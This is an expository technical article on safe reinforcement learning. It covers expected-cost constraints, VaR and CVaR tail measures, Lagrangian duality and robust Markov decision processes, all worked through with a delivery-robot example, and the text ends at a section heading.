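# Constrained, regularised and robust reinforcement learning for worst-case outcomes

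## What is being optimised, and what counts as the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard aim is the highest average reward. That average can be high even when a small share of cases ends in disaster, and in driving or medicine those few cases may matter more than all the others. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on some measure of harm. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a penalty to the objective, such as one for straying from a trusted way of acting. Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still works when the environment is worse than the designers assumed. Many algorithms combine these ideas.

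### Policy, return and critic

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the agent is in a state s_t (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery level) and takes an action a_t. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′, and the agent receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return

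J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

the expected sum of discounted rewards, or long-run reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later. The symbol E_π stands for an average over all the courses an episode might take under π, each weighted by its probability.

Outside small problems nobody can work out J_r exactly, and the agent has to learn from samples. Many algorithms therefore train a critic, a function that predicts future reward from a state and an action:

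Q_r(s, a) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ].

A second critic can predict future harm in the same way.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose that a delivery robot chooses between two corridors. The Fast route earns more, and now and then something goes badly wrong on it.

| Route | Reward | Cost of a trip | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 100 with probability 0.02, otherwise 0 | 2 |
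| Slow | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each trip is a single decision, so discounting does not matter. The mean cost of the Fast route is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2, but 98 trips in 100 have a cost of 0 and the other 2 have a cost of 100. An agent that maximises return always takes the Fast route, because its reward is 10 rather than 6 and the reward does not include the cost.

A firm with thousands of robots and a repair budget may need to know only that the mean cost is 2, but the owner of a single robot with an irreplaceable load cares about the possible cost of 100. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey from control theory, gives this as the key limitation of what it calls the risk-neutral approach, which ignores everything about the distribution of costs except the mean. The mean is also hard to estimate from a few trips. A robot that has made ten trips on the Fast route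 has most likely incurred no cost, and a critic that learns from those trips will then predict none.

### Costs, budgets and prices

A cost is a harm signal that the designers keep apart from the reward. The agent incurs c(s_t, a_t) at each step, these amounts add up over an episode to C = Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t), and the designers set a budget d. With the limit on expected cost, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

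maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) = E_π[C] ≤ d.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat this as the standard form of safe reinforcement learning, with a cost and a budget for each hazard in the task. A budget can also limit the probability of failure. If c is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise, J_c is that probability, apart from the discounting.

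For a small problem with a known model, linear programming finds the best policy. Learning algorithms more often use a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which puts a price on cost:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm raises λ when the policy's cost exceeds the limit d and lowers it when the cost is below d, so the designers choose d and the algorithm sets λ. They could instead fix λ in advance, but Kushwaha and colleagues point out that fixed weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit.

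Choosing the budget is also difficult. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) lists this first among the drawbacks of constrained methods, because a badly chosen threshold is too permissive or too restrictive.

### Measuring the tail

A budget on expected cost treats the Fast route exactly like a corridor that costs 2 on every trip. To tell them apart, the constraint needs a different risk measure ρ, meaning a rule that turns the whole distribution of C into one number. The mean is one such rule. Value at risk (VaR) is another:

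VaR_α(C) = the smallest t for which P(C ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 it is the cost that at most 5% of trips exceed. Banks adopted it as their standard measure, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, attacked it on the ground that it answers an odd question. VaR gives the *smallest* loss among the worst 5% of cases, so two portfolios can have the same VaR and very different disasters beyond it. They proposed to ask for the expected loss in those cases instead. The answer is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), for which they prefer the name expected shortfall. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020), a work on engineering design, writes it as an average of VaR over the worst share α:

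CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du.

At α = 1 this is the mean cost, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the largest possible cost. Designers therefore choose α according to how much they care about the extreme rather than the average.

Many texts, including *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), first introduce CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. This definition agrees with the integral above when the distribution is continuous. When the cost takes only a few values, as on the Fast route, the event "cost at least VaR" can have a probability far greater than α, so the average includes harmless trips. Acerbi and Tasche give a correction term that removes this excess, but the integral is already correct without it. The 2026 paper also expresses CVaR as a minimisation, which holds for both continuous and discrete distributions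 and suits learning algorithms.

### Regularisers

A regulariser Ω(π) is a term in the objective that penalises some property of the policy, with a weight β that sets how much it counts. The property need not be a harm. A common choice is distance from a reference policy π_ref that people already trust, measured by the KL divergence. In a given state s it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_a π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

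The divergence of π from π_ref is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. It becomes infinite if π sometimes takes an action that π_ref never takes, so the choice of reference matters a good deal. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the two policies usually changes its value.

Other regularisers penalise risk itself. García and Fernández describe methods that maximise return minus β times a risk term, which may be the variance of the total reward or the probability of ending in an error state. They criticise variance because it penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones and can understate rare, severe events. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss a more ambitious penalty, on the agent's impact on its surroundings. Their simplest version measures how far the present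 state is from the initial one, but they note that this would make the agent resist every change, including changes that people make. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

### The common template

All of this fits into one formula:

maximise J_r(π) − β Ω(π) subject to ρ(C) ≤ d.

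Wang and Chapman set out a similar general problem, an objective with any number of constraints, in which each quantity may be a mean, a quantile, an average above a quantile or a maximum. The return rewards the robot for doing its task; without it, the robot could stay in its dock. The regulariser expresses a preference that enough extra reward can outweigh, whereas a policy that breaks the constraint is inadmissible whatever its return. ρ determines which feature of the costs the budget d applies to. If β is zero and ρ is the mean, the formula reduces to the CMDP. If there is no constraint and Ω is a KL divergence, it describes training that stays near a reference policy.

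Robust versions replace the single transition model by an uncertainty set U, a collection of models that might turn out to be true:

maximise min_{P∈U} J_r(π; P) − β Ω(π) subject to max_{P∈U} ρ(C; π, P) ≤ d.

The model that gives the lowest return may not be the one that gives the highest cost. On the Fast route, the reward is 10 whether or not there is an accident, so if a designer lets only the accident probability vary and plans for the lowest return, the route looks as attractive as before. Only the robust constraint accounts for the risk of an accident.

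The template does not specify the cost signal, so designers have to choose it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase that is in its way. Its designers can penalise broken vases, but it may not be feasible to foresee and penalise every other kind of damage, and a harm that appears in neither c nor Ω does not affect the result.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

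In work on safe reinforcement learning, "worst case" can mean an unlucky run in an environment with known probabilities, the least favourable of several candidate environments, or an adversary who tampers with what the agent sees or does. In 2015, García and Fernández distinguished bad luck, which they called inherent uncertainty, from model error, which they called parameter uncertainty.

With bad luck, the model is right and the dice fall badly. Everyone agrees that the accident probability is 0.02, and this happens to be the trip with the accident. The strictest response is to judge each policy by its worst possible course of events w:

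maximise over π the minimum over w of Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t).

García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger (1994) in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and the other 310, leaving out a term common to both. In the worst case, the first policy's return falls to 44, while the second still gets 310. Giving up one point on average to avoid a loss of 267 looks sensible, but the worst-case criterion ignores probability, so an accident on one trip in a billion would count as much as an accident on one in fifty. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett (2003) tried a learning algorithm of this type in a simulated world with a cliff, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Heger himself had proposed disregarding outcomes with a probability below some α, which comes close to VaR. In this sense, tail measures are a milder form of the worst-case criterion.

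Model error is another matter. The figure 0.02 came from somewhere, perhaps from a few hundred trips or a simulator, and the true figure may be higher. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) shows the usual construction. It starts from a nominal model P°, the best guess, and admits every model within a stated distance of it; the paper does the same for the rewards, with a separate distance. A robust Markov decision process then has the objective that *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

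maximise over π the minimum over P ∈ U of E_{π,P}[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ].

The second paper, like most of this literature, assumes that U is rectangular, meaning that the set for one state and action is independent of the set for any other. The search for the worst model can then run separately for each state-action pair, which keeps the problem tractable.

A robust policy in this sense still maximises an average, though under a pessimistic model, and it may accept a small chance of ruin if that average stays high. Someone who fears both a wrong model and bad luck needs to optimise a tail measure under the worst model in the uncertainty set. The two concerns are not entirely separate, since García and Fernández cite proofs that maximising a certain exponential function of the total reward under one model is equivalent to solving a robust problem.

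While the agent is acting, an adversary can falsify its observations or alter its actions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that falsifies only the observations. The true state is s, but the agent sees and acts on ν(s), which comes from a set of nearby states. The paper gives the example of a car that drives into a wall because its satellite positioning is slightly off. It also constructs a three-state environment where the policy that is optimal on true observations earns nothing once the adversary misreports the states, while purely random actions still earn something. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the adversary alters only the action. The agent chooses a_t, and the environment receives a_t + δ_t, where no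 component of δ_t exceeds a bound ε. For the delivery robot, a false observation could be a smudged lens that makes the Fast corridor look like the Slow one, and an altered action could be a shove at the junction.

Protection against one of these does not carry over to the others. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains why this is so for false observations and changed dynamics. If a policy acts similarly in similar states, a small error in its observations barely changes what it does. But when a floor is more slippery than expected, a robot observes its state correctly and chooses its action before it slips, so acting similarly in similar states does not guarantee protection.

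### The problem as stated in 2015 and 2016, and since

García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They sorted the first kind into four groups by criterion: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other, the last of which included VaR. They noted that one algorithm using CVaR had been shown to work only in a simple problem with 14 states. A year later Amodei and colleagues reviewed criteria meant to prevent rare catastrophes, including worst-case performance, limits on the probability of very bad results and penalties on variance. They wrote that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks, although this should be possible in principle for some of them.

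That description is out of date. Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks with a regulariser based on KL divergence in ten environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, and made them much harder to mislead. Usage has shifted as well. Kushwaha and colleagues call the constrained criterion the prevalent one. By default they take the constraint to be a limit on expected cost, with VaR and CVaR as alternatives. They treat robust reinforcement learning, one of the four groups of 2015, as a neighbouring field with a different problem.

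Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a common test bed of more than sixty tasks in which random or adversarial disturbances can affect the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. They ran standard, robust and safe algorithms on a selection of the tasks. On the harder ones, the algorithms often performed poorly even with only one kind of disturbance.

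## Up to 1999: reward under a limit on expected cost

A limit on expected cost is the oldest constraint in this field. Operations researchers had worked out most of its theory before anyone used it in reinforcement learning. They wanted to control systems that change partly at random, such as queues and road networks, while staying within limits on money or quality.

In *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962), Derman showed that linear programming finds the optimal rule for several control problems with finitely many states and decisions. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and can be solved quickly and reliably. In *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972), Derman and Veinott minimised long-run average cost under linear conditions on how often the system visits each state and takes each action. Earlier solutions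 had assumed that under any fixed rule the system settles into a single group of recurring states. Their solution also covered systems that can end up in different groups, a case that later caused difficulties.

Arizona used the theory on its highways. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model of random wear and repair that produced a maintenance policy for each mile of a 7,400-mile network. The paper reports that the system saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. *20/30 Hindsight* (Wang and Zaniewski, 1996) explains that the linear program minimised total spending subject to the constraint that the roads stayed at specified standards.

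Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought this work together. The book reduces finite constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) to linear programs, then extends the results to problems with infinitely many states and actions.

### The linear program

The return is not a linear function of the policy. Suppose a robot reaches a second junction only if it turns left at the first, which it does with probability p. At the second junction it takes a hazardous shortcut with probability q, so its overall probability of taking the shortcut is pq. A policy with p = q = 1 always takes the shortcut and one with p = q = 0 never does, but the policy halfway between, with p = q = ½, takes it a quarter of the time rather than half. Longer tasks involve products of many more probabilities, so a search over policies has to deal with a curved, irregular objective.

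The way out is to choose different variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

x(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

In the example, the shortcut now has a variable of its own in place of the product pq. Return and expected cost become weighted sums,

J_r = Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a) and J_c = Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) c(s, a),

and both are linear in x. If μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, the CMDP is the linear program

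maximise Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The first condition, flow conservation, requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. This prevents a solution from counting reward in a state without also counting the visits needed to reach it. The second condition limits expected cost, with a separate limit for each harm if the task has several.

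Once the solver has found x, the policy follows by taking proportions: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). In a state that the policy never visits, any action will do. This policy depends only on the current state, and no policy with a memory can do better. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay based partly on Altman's book, gives the proof. For any policy, with or without memory, we can form a memoryless policy that chooses actions in each state in the proportions given by the original policy's occupancy measure. The occupancy measures of the two policies satisfy the same flow equations, which have only one solution, so the policies have equal return and equal cost.

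Many texts multiply x by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution, which requires multiplying the budget d by the same factor. Kushwaha and colleagues scale x but not d, so with γ = 0.99 their program allows a hundred times the intended cost.

### The robot with a budget of 1

For the delivery robot there is one state and one decision. Let p be the probability of taking the Fast route. The expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and the expected cost is 2p. With a budget d = 1 the program is

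maximise 6 + 4p subject to 2p ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The answer is p = ½, so the robot takes each route half the time. Its expected reward is 8, and it uses the whole budget. Always taking Fast would exceed the limit, while Slow uses none of the budget.

So the best policy chooses at random between Slow and Fast. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy among its best, because a linear program always has a solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and without a cost limit the corners are the deterministic policies. The robot's region is the line from "always Slow" to "always Fast". The budget cuts that line partway along, creating a new corner at a policy that mixes the two.

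The solution usually needs little randomness. At a corner, a linear program has no more positive variables than conditions, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. With |S| states and n cost limits there are |S| + n conditions, and each visited state needs at least one positive variable. The whole policy therefore has at most n actions beyond the first in each state, so a robot with a thousand junctions and one cost limit needs to choose at random at no more than one junction. Feinberg and Shwartz proved the same bound for problems with countably infinite states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996).

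Even so, random choices can be hard to defend. On a road network, resurfacing with probability 0.3 can mean resurfacing 30% of the miles in a given condition. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions driverless cars as a harder case, since randomness makes it more difficult to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it. But without randomness, the robot's reward would drop from 8 to 6, and in larger problems even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

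The essay gives Feinberg's proof of this. The proof turns a road map into a decision process in which towns are states, roads are actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. A tour that visits all N towns once and returns home, repeated forever, has a value of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can require the value to equal this number, and the only deterministic policies that satisfy them are such tours. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is a classic hard problem.

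### Why a price can replace the limit

Imagine that an opponent sets the price λ in the Lagrangian L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) after seeing the policy, and wants L to be as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent raises λ without end and L falls without end. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L is simply the return. The constrained problem is therefore

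max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

If the order is reversed, the opponent chooses the multiplier λ ≥ 0 first and the agent responds with the best policy for that λ. The resulting value is g(λ) = max_π L(π, λ). For every λ, g(λ) is at least as high as the constrained optimum, because the multiplier term never lowers the value of a policy that meets the cost limit. Strong duality holds when the minimum of g equals the constrained optimum.

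To see why a CMDP has this property, write L in terms of the occupancy measure:

L(x, λ) = Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) [ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) ] + λd.

L combines the reward and the cost weighted by λ into one linear function of x, and for a fixed x it is also linear in λ. The possible occupancy measures form a bounded convex set, so a mixture of any two is also the occupancy measure of some policy. Sion's minimax theorem therefore allows the order of optimisation over x and λ to be swapped without changing the value. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, sketch this argument and point out where it depends on a single transition model. If the worst model for the reward differs from the worst model for the cost, the two sums contain different occupancy measures and can't be combined into one linear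 function of x.

For the robot, L = 6 + 4p − λ(2p − 1) = 6 + λ + (4 − 2λ)p. The best response and the resulting value are:

| Price λ | Best policy at that price | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 | always Fast | 10 − λ |
| exactly 2 | any mixture | 8 |
| above 2 | always Slow | 6 + λ |

The lowest value of g is 8, at λ = 2, which matches the answer from the linear program. If the robot may not toss a coin, its best permitted reward is 6, but the lowest value of g is still 8. The difference of 2 is a duality gap, which arises because the two deterministic policies alone do not form a convex set.

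The multiplier also gives the rate at which reward rises with the budget d. Raising d from 1 to 1.1 lets the robot take Fast 55% of the time and earn 8.2, a gain of 0.2 for 0.1 of extra cost, or 2 per unit. Once d reaches 2, the robot can always take Fast, and raising d further adds no reward.

A second linear program finds this price directly. Altman's book derives it by dynamic programming, the method that solves a decision problem by working out the value of each state from the values of its successors:

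minimise Σ_s μ(s) V(s) + λd over V and λ ≥ 0

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

For a given λ, the smallest V that meets these conditions is the best achievable value from each state when each unit of cost subtracts λ from the reward. In the robot's case, V must be at least 10 − 2λ and at least 6, so V + λ is smallest at λ = 2 and V = 6, which again gives 8. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had shown that, under suitable conditions, there is also no duality gap with countably many states.

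### A fixed penalty is not a constraint

The table shows why designers cannot simply set λ = 2, subtract twice the cost from the reward, and run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The robot always takes Fast and exceeds the budget when λ is below 2, and always takes Slow when λ is above 2. At exactly 2, every policy scores the same, including "always Fast", so the modified reward does not favour the mixture that uses exactly the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. The essay challenges the conjecture of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that a single reward signal can express every goal. It argues that the conjecture does not hold for problems with limits if the states and actions stay the same.

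The essay compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same average result against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play gives that opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, half-and-half is the robot's only policy that an opponent who controls λ cannot exploit. An algorithm therefore has to keep adjusting λ while it learns, and even then the policy may swing between the two extremes instead of settling. The gradient methods for large problems have the same difficulty.

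Other penalties can select a mixture. Subtracting the *square* of the expected cost gives 6 + 4p − 4p², which is highest at p = ½. But a weight of 1 on that penalty meets the budget only because it happens to fit these rewards. With a fixed penalty, the amount of harm depends on how much reward is on offer. If the Fast route's reward rises from 10 to 14, the objective becomes 6 + 8p − 4p² and the robot always takes Fast, so its expected cost is twice the budget. Under the constraint, it would still take Fast half the time, and the multiplier would rise from 2 to 4.

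### When the best plan changes on the way

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming, a plan that is optimal from the start remains optimal from every state it may reach. This principle can fail under a limit on expected cost, because the cost the agent may incur in one state depends on what it would have incurred in others.

Haviv gave the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) repeats it with the same numbers. The expected share of time in "bad" states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability ½ the system enters a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, the only state with a choice of actions. Action a earns $10 per step, while action b earns $20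 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states. Judged from the start, choosing b would break the limit, since ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%, so the optimal plan chooses a. But for someone who begins at y, b is within the limit and earns twice as much. The plan still requires a at y, even though the system can no longer enter the group of states that put b over the limit.

Chong and colleagues answer that the plan is still optimal at y, but for a different budget, because the unlucky branch has used up part of the allowance and left 5% for y. They prove that the Bellman equation still holds along the optimal plan once the reward includes the weighted cost. But they concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, who objected to the form of the constraint, and they add an example that strengthens his case. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%, and has a tiny chance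 of winning the lottery, without which they could not afford a yacht. If the chance of winning was below 1 in 11, the optimal plan after a win is to squander everything, because the winning branch is so improbable that even certain ruin there hardly changes the average.

Haviv's own remedy was to require every run of the process, except for a set with probability zero, to stay within the limit. This works in the lottery example, but it rules out every policy in his original example, because half the runs exceed 12.5% whatever the decision at y. Chong and colleagues would place limits only on what a decision can still affect. At y, these limits would apply to the two groups of states that a and b lead to, making b the right choice from both starting points.

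### Rare disasters within the budget

The lottery example also applies to safety, where it is the main objection to the CMDP. An average weighs each disaster by its probability, so a policy can meet the limit and still allow almost any harm that is rare enough. The robot that takes Fast half the time has an accident costing 100 on one trip in a hundred, or an expected ten accidents in a thousand trips. If that accident instead cost 10,000 and were a hundred times rarer, the mean cost of the Fast route would still be 2, so the linear program and its solution would not change. The budget of 1 also holds only before the coin toss. Whenever the toss selects the Fast corridor, the robot's expected cost on that trip is 2.

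Some problems require the cost to stay within the limit with certainty, not just on average. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) shows that a discounted problem with such a limit reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, which dynamic programming can solve. For the robot, though, such a limit rules out the Fast route completely if it is below 100 and otherwise permits it on every trip. The probability of the accident makes no difference, which was also the weakness of the worst-case criterion.

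Despite this objection, the CMDP has the advantage of keeping reward and harm in separate units. A firm does not have to decide in advance how many deliveries an accident is worth. It can set d = 1, which for this robot means at most one accident per hundred trips on average, and people who know nothing about the reward function can discuss whether that is acceptable. The multiplier then gives the exchange rate that their choice implies, which is 2 units of reward per unit of cost, or 200 per accident. If no policy can meet the budget, the linear program has no solution, so the designers find out before the robot moves, whereas a fixed penalty would still have produced a policy.

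All of these calculations assume the transition model is known. If the true probability of an accident is 0.04 instead of 0.02, the half-and-half policy has an expected cost of 2, twice its budget, even though the program was solved correctly.

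## 1973 to 2013: planning for the worst transition model

Designers who doubt their transition model can plan with a robust Markov decision process, in which the best policy has the highest return under the worst model in an uncertainty set U. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the model.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, credits Satia and Lave (1973) with the first paper on the subject. They gave each state and action its own set of possible transition probabilities, and noted the similarity to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, in which two opponents jointly control a random process. Heger brought worst-case reasoning to reinforcement learning in 1994. His criterion is the extreme case in which nature may assign any probabilities to the possible outcomes, so on the Fast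 route it would make the accident certain. In 2005, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* gave practical algorithms for smaller sets of transition probabilities, and most later work builds on them.

### One robust update

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimisation to ordinary dynamic programming:

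V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

U(s, a) contains the candidate distributions for the next state after action a in state s. The reward depends on the next state because harm often depends on how an action turns out. In an ordinary Markov decision process, we could replace this reward with its average over next states, but in a robust one that average depends on which candidate distribution applies.

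An update starts from a guess at V. For each action, the inner minimisation finds the distribution with the lowest expected value. The agent then takes the action with the highest worst-case value. Doing this in every state gives a new V, and the procedure repeats. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below a hundredth of its original size in 44 rounds. Ordinary value iteration converges at the same rate, and the robust version adds only the inner minimisation.

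For the delivery robot a trip is a single decision, so one update solves the problem. Put a price of 1 on each unit of cost, so that an accident turns the reward of 10 into −90. If the accident probability is p, Fast is worth 10 − 100p and Slow is worth 6:

| What the designers assume about p | Worst p | Fast | Slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.02 | 0.02 | 8 | 6 | Fast |
| anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 6 | Slow |

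The choice depends only on the upper end of the probability range, and switches to Slow when that end passes 0.04. Choosing Slow loses 2 per trip if the true probability is 0.02 and gains 1 if it is 0.05. The calculation is simple because the penalty is fixed. A cost budget that must hold under the worst model is harder to handle because strong duality can fail, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

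### The worst model in an interval and in a KL ball

The algorithm solves the inner minimisation for every state and action in every round, so in larger problems this step has to be fast. The value of ending up in s′ is z(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).

With an interval set, each probability p(s′) lies between a lower and an upper limit, and the probabilities sum to 1. Moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one always lowers the expected value, so the expected value is lowest when no such move is possible. To find this worst-case distribution, every outcome starts at its lower limit, and the remaining probability goes to the worst outcome until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. On the Fast route, the limits are 0.01 and 0.05 for an accident, and 0.95 and 0.99 for a safe trip. The lower limits add up to 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 all goes to the accident,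 raising its probability to 0.05.

Another common set is a ball around the nominal distribution p°. It contains every p whose KL divergence from p° is at most κ, and the inner problem is

minimise Σ p(s′) z(s′) subject to Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p°(s′) ) ≤ κ and Σ p(s′) = 1.

With thousands of possible next states, this is a search over thousands of numbers. A multiplier reduces it to a search over one. Put a price θ > 0 on divergence, as λ puts a price on cost:

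Σ p(s′) z(s′) + θ ( Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p°(s′) ) − κ ).

For a fixed θ, the minimum over distributions is the point where all the derivatives with respect to p(s′) are equal, since otherwise a small shift of probability between two outcomes would lower the total. So z(s′) + θ log( p(s′) / p°(s′) ) has the same value for every s′, and therefore

p(s′) = p°(s′) e^(−z(s′)/θ) / Σ_s″ p°(s″) e^(−z(s″)/θ).

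The worst model multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse, then rescales so that the total is 1. Substituting this back gives the dual problem, which has a single variable:

maximise −θ log( Σ p°(s′) e^(−z(s′)/θ) ) − θκ over θ > 0.

The original problem is convex and p° lies strictly inside the ball, so by strong duality the two problems have the same value. The dual objective is concave in θ, so a line search over θ is enough to solve it. As κ grows, the optimal θ shrinks towards 0 and the value falls to that of the worst possible outcome, which is Heger's criterion.

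For the robot, a radius of κ = 0.0163 gives θ ≈ 106. The formula then raises the accident probability from 0.02 to 0.05, so Fast is worth 5, the same value as with the interval.

A KL ball gives zero probability to any outcome whose nominal probability is zero, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. A robot that has made ten trips without an accident, and uses its observed frequencies as the nominal model, would therefore treat accidents as impossible however large the ball's radius. An interval set allows for accidents if its upper limit on their probability is above zero.

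### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

Both calculations deal with one state and one action at a time. If the set is rectangular, meaning that nature chooses the distribution for each state and action independently, the worst distributions together form a single model in U, and the Bellman equation gives the return under that model. Grand-Clément shows that, for a fixed policy, finding the worst model means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which nature's "actions" are the available distributions and the rewards have the opposite sign. When the set is rectangular, an optimal robust policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

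A small example, simplified from Grand-Clément's, shows what goes wrong otherwise. One unknown number p, between 0 and 1, affects two states. In state A the agent earns 1 − p. In state B it can earn 0 safely, or gamble and earn 2p − 1 on average. The task ends after one step. The worst p for A is 1, while the worst p for a gambler in B is 0. The robust Bellman equation allows both at once and values each state at 0, but p cannot be 0 and 1 together. If the agent starts in A or B with equal probability, and gambles half the time when in B, it earns

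½ (1 − p) + ½ × ½ (2p − 1) = ¼

whatever p is. An agent that is certain to start in B should never gamble. The best action in B therefore depends on where the agent might have started, as in Haviv's example of a limit on expected cost, and no table of separate state values can express that.

### Uncertainty shared between the actions in one state

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied sets that are rectangular only by state: nature chooses separately for each state, but one choice may affect all the actions there. If each state's set is closed and convex, a robust Bellman equation still holds, with the agent choosing probabilities in place of a single action:

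V(s) = max_{π(·|s)} min_{P_s ∈ U(s)} Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

The optimal policy still needs no memory, but it may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the robot has two Fast corridors, and a pipe is leaking somewhere between them. Each corridor's accident probability lies between 0.01 and 0.05, and the two add up to 0.06. If the robot must choose a single action, it takes Slow, which earns 6, because each Fast corridor earns only 5 in its worst case. But if it tosses a coin to choose between the Fast corridors, its overall accident probability is 0.03 wherever the leak is, and it earns 7. The coin helps because the transition model is fixed before the toss. Grand-Clément shows that the policy never needs to mix more actions in a state than one plus the dimension of that state's uncertainty set. Here the dimension is one, because either accident probability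 determines the other, so two actions are enough.

Exact solutions can be irrational, however, even when every number in the problem is rational. In one such example from Grand-Clément, with two states and two actions, the optimal probability is √3 − 1. Ordinary Markov decision processes do not have this difficulty because they can be solved as linear programs, and a solvable linear program with rational data always has a rational solution.

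The convexity condition is also essential. Suppose one of two buttons always gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and nature decides once which is which. The best memoryless policy presses each button half the time. With γ = 0.9 and a press every second step, its worst-case return is about 2.4. A policy with memory can press a button at random, learn from the result which one gives the reward, and press that one from then on, for a return of about 4.3. If the set also contains the models in between, nature can make both buttons give the reward half the time, so there is nothing to learn and memory no longer helps.

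### General sets

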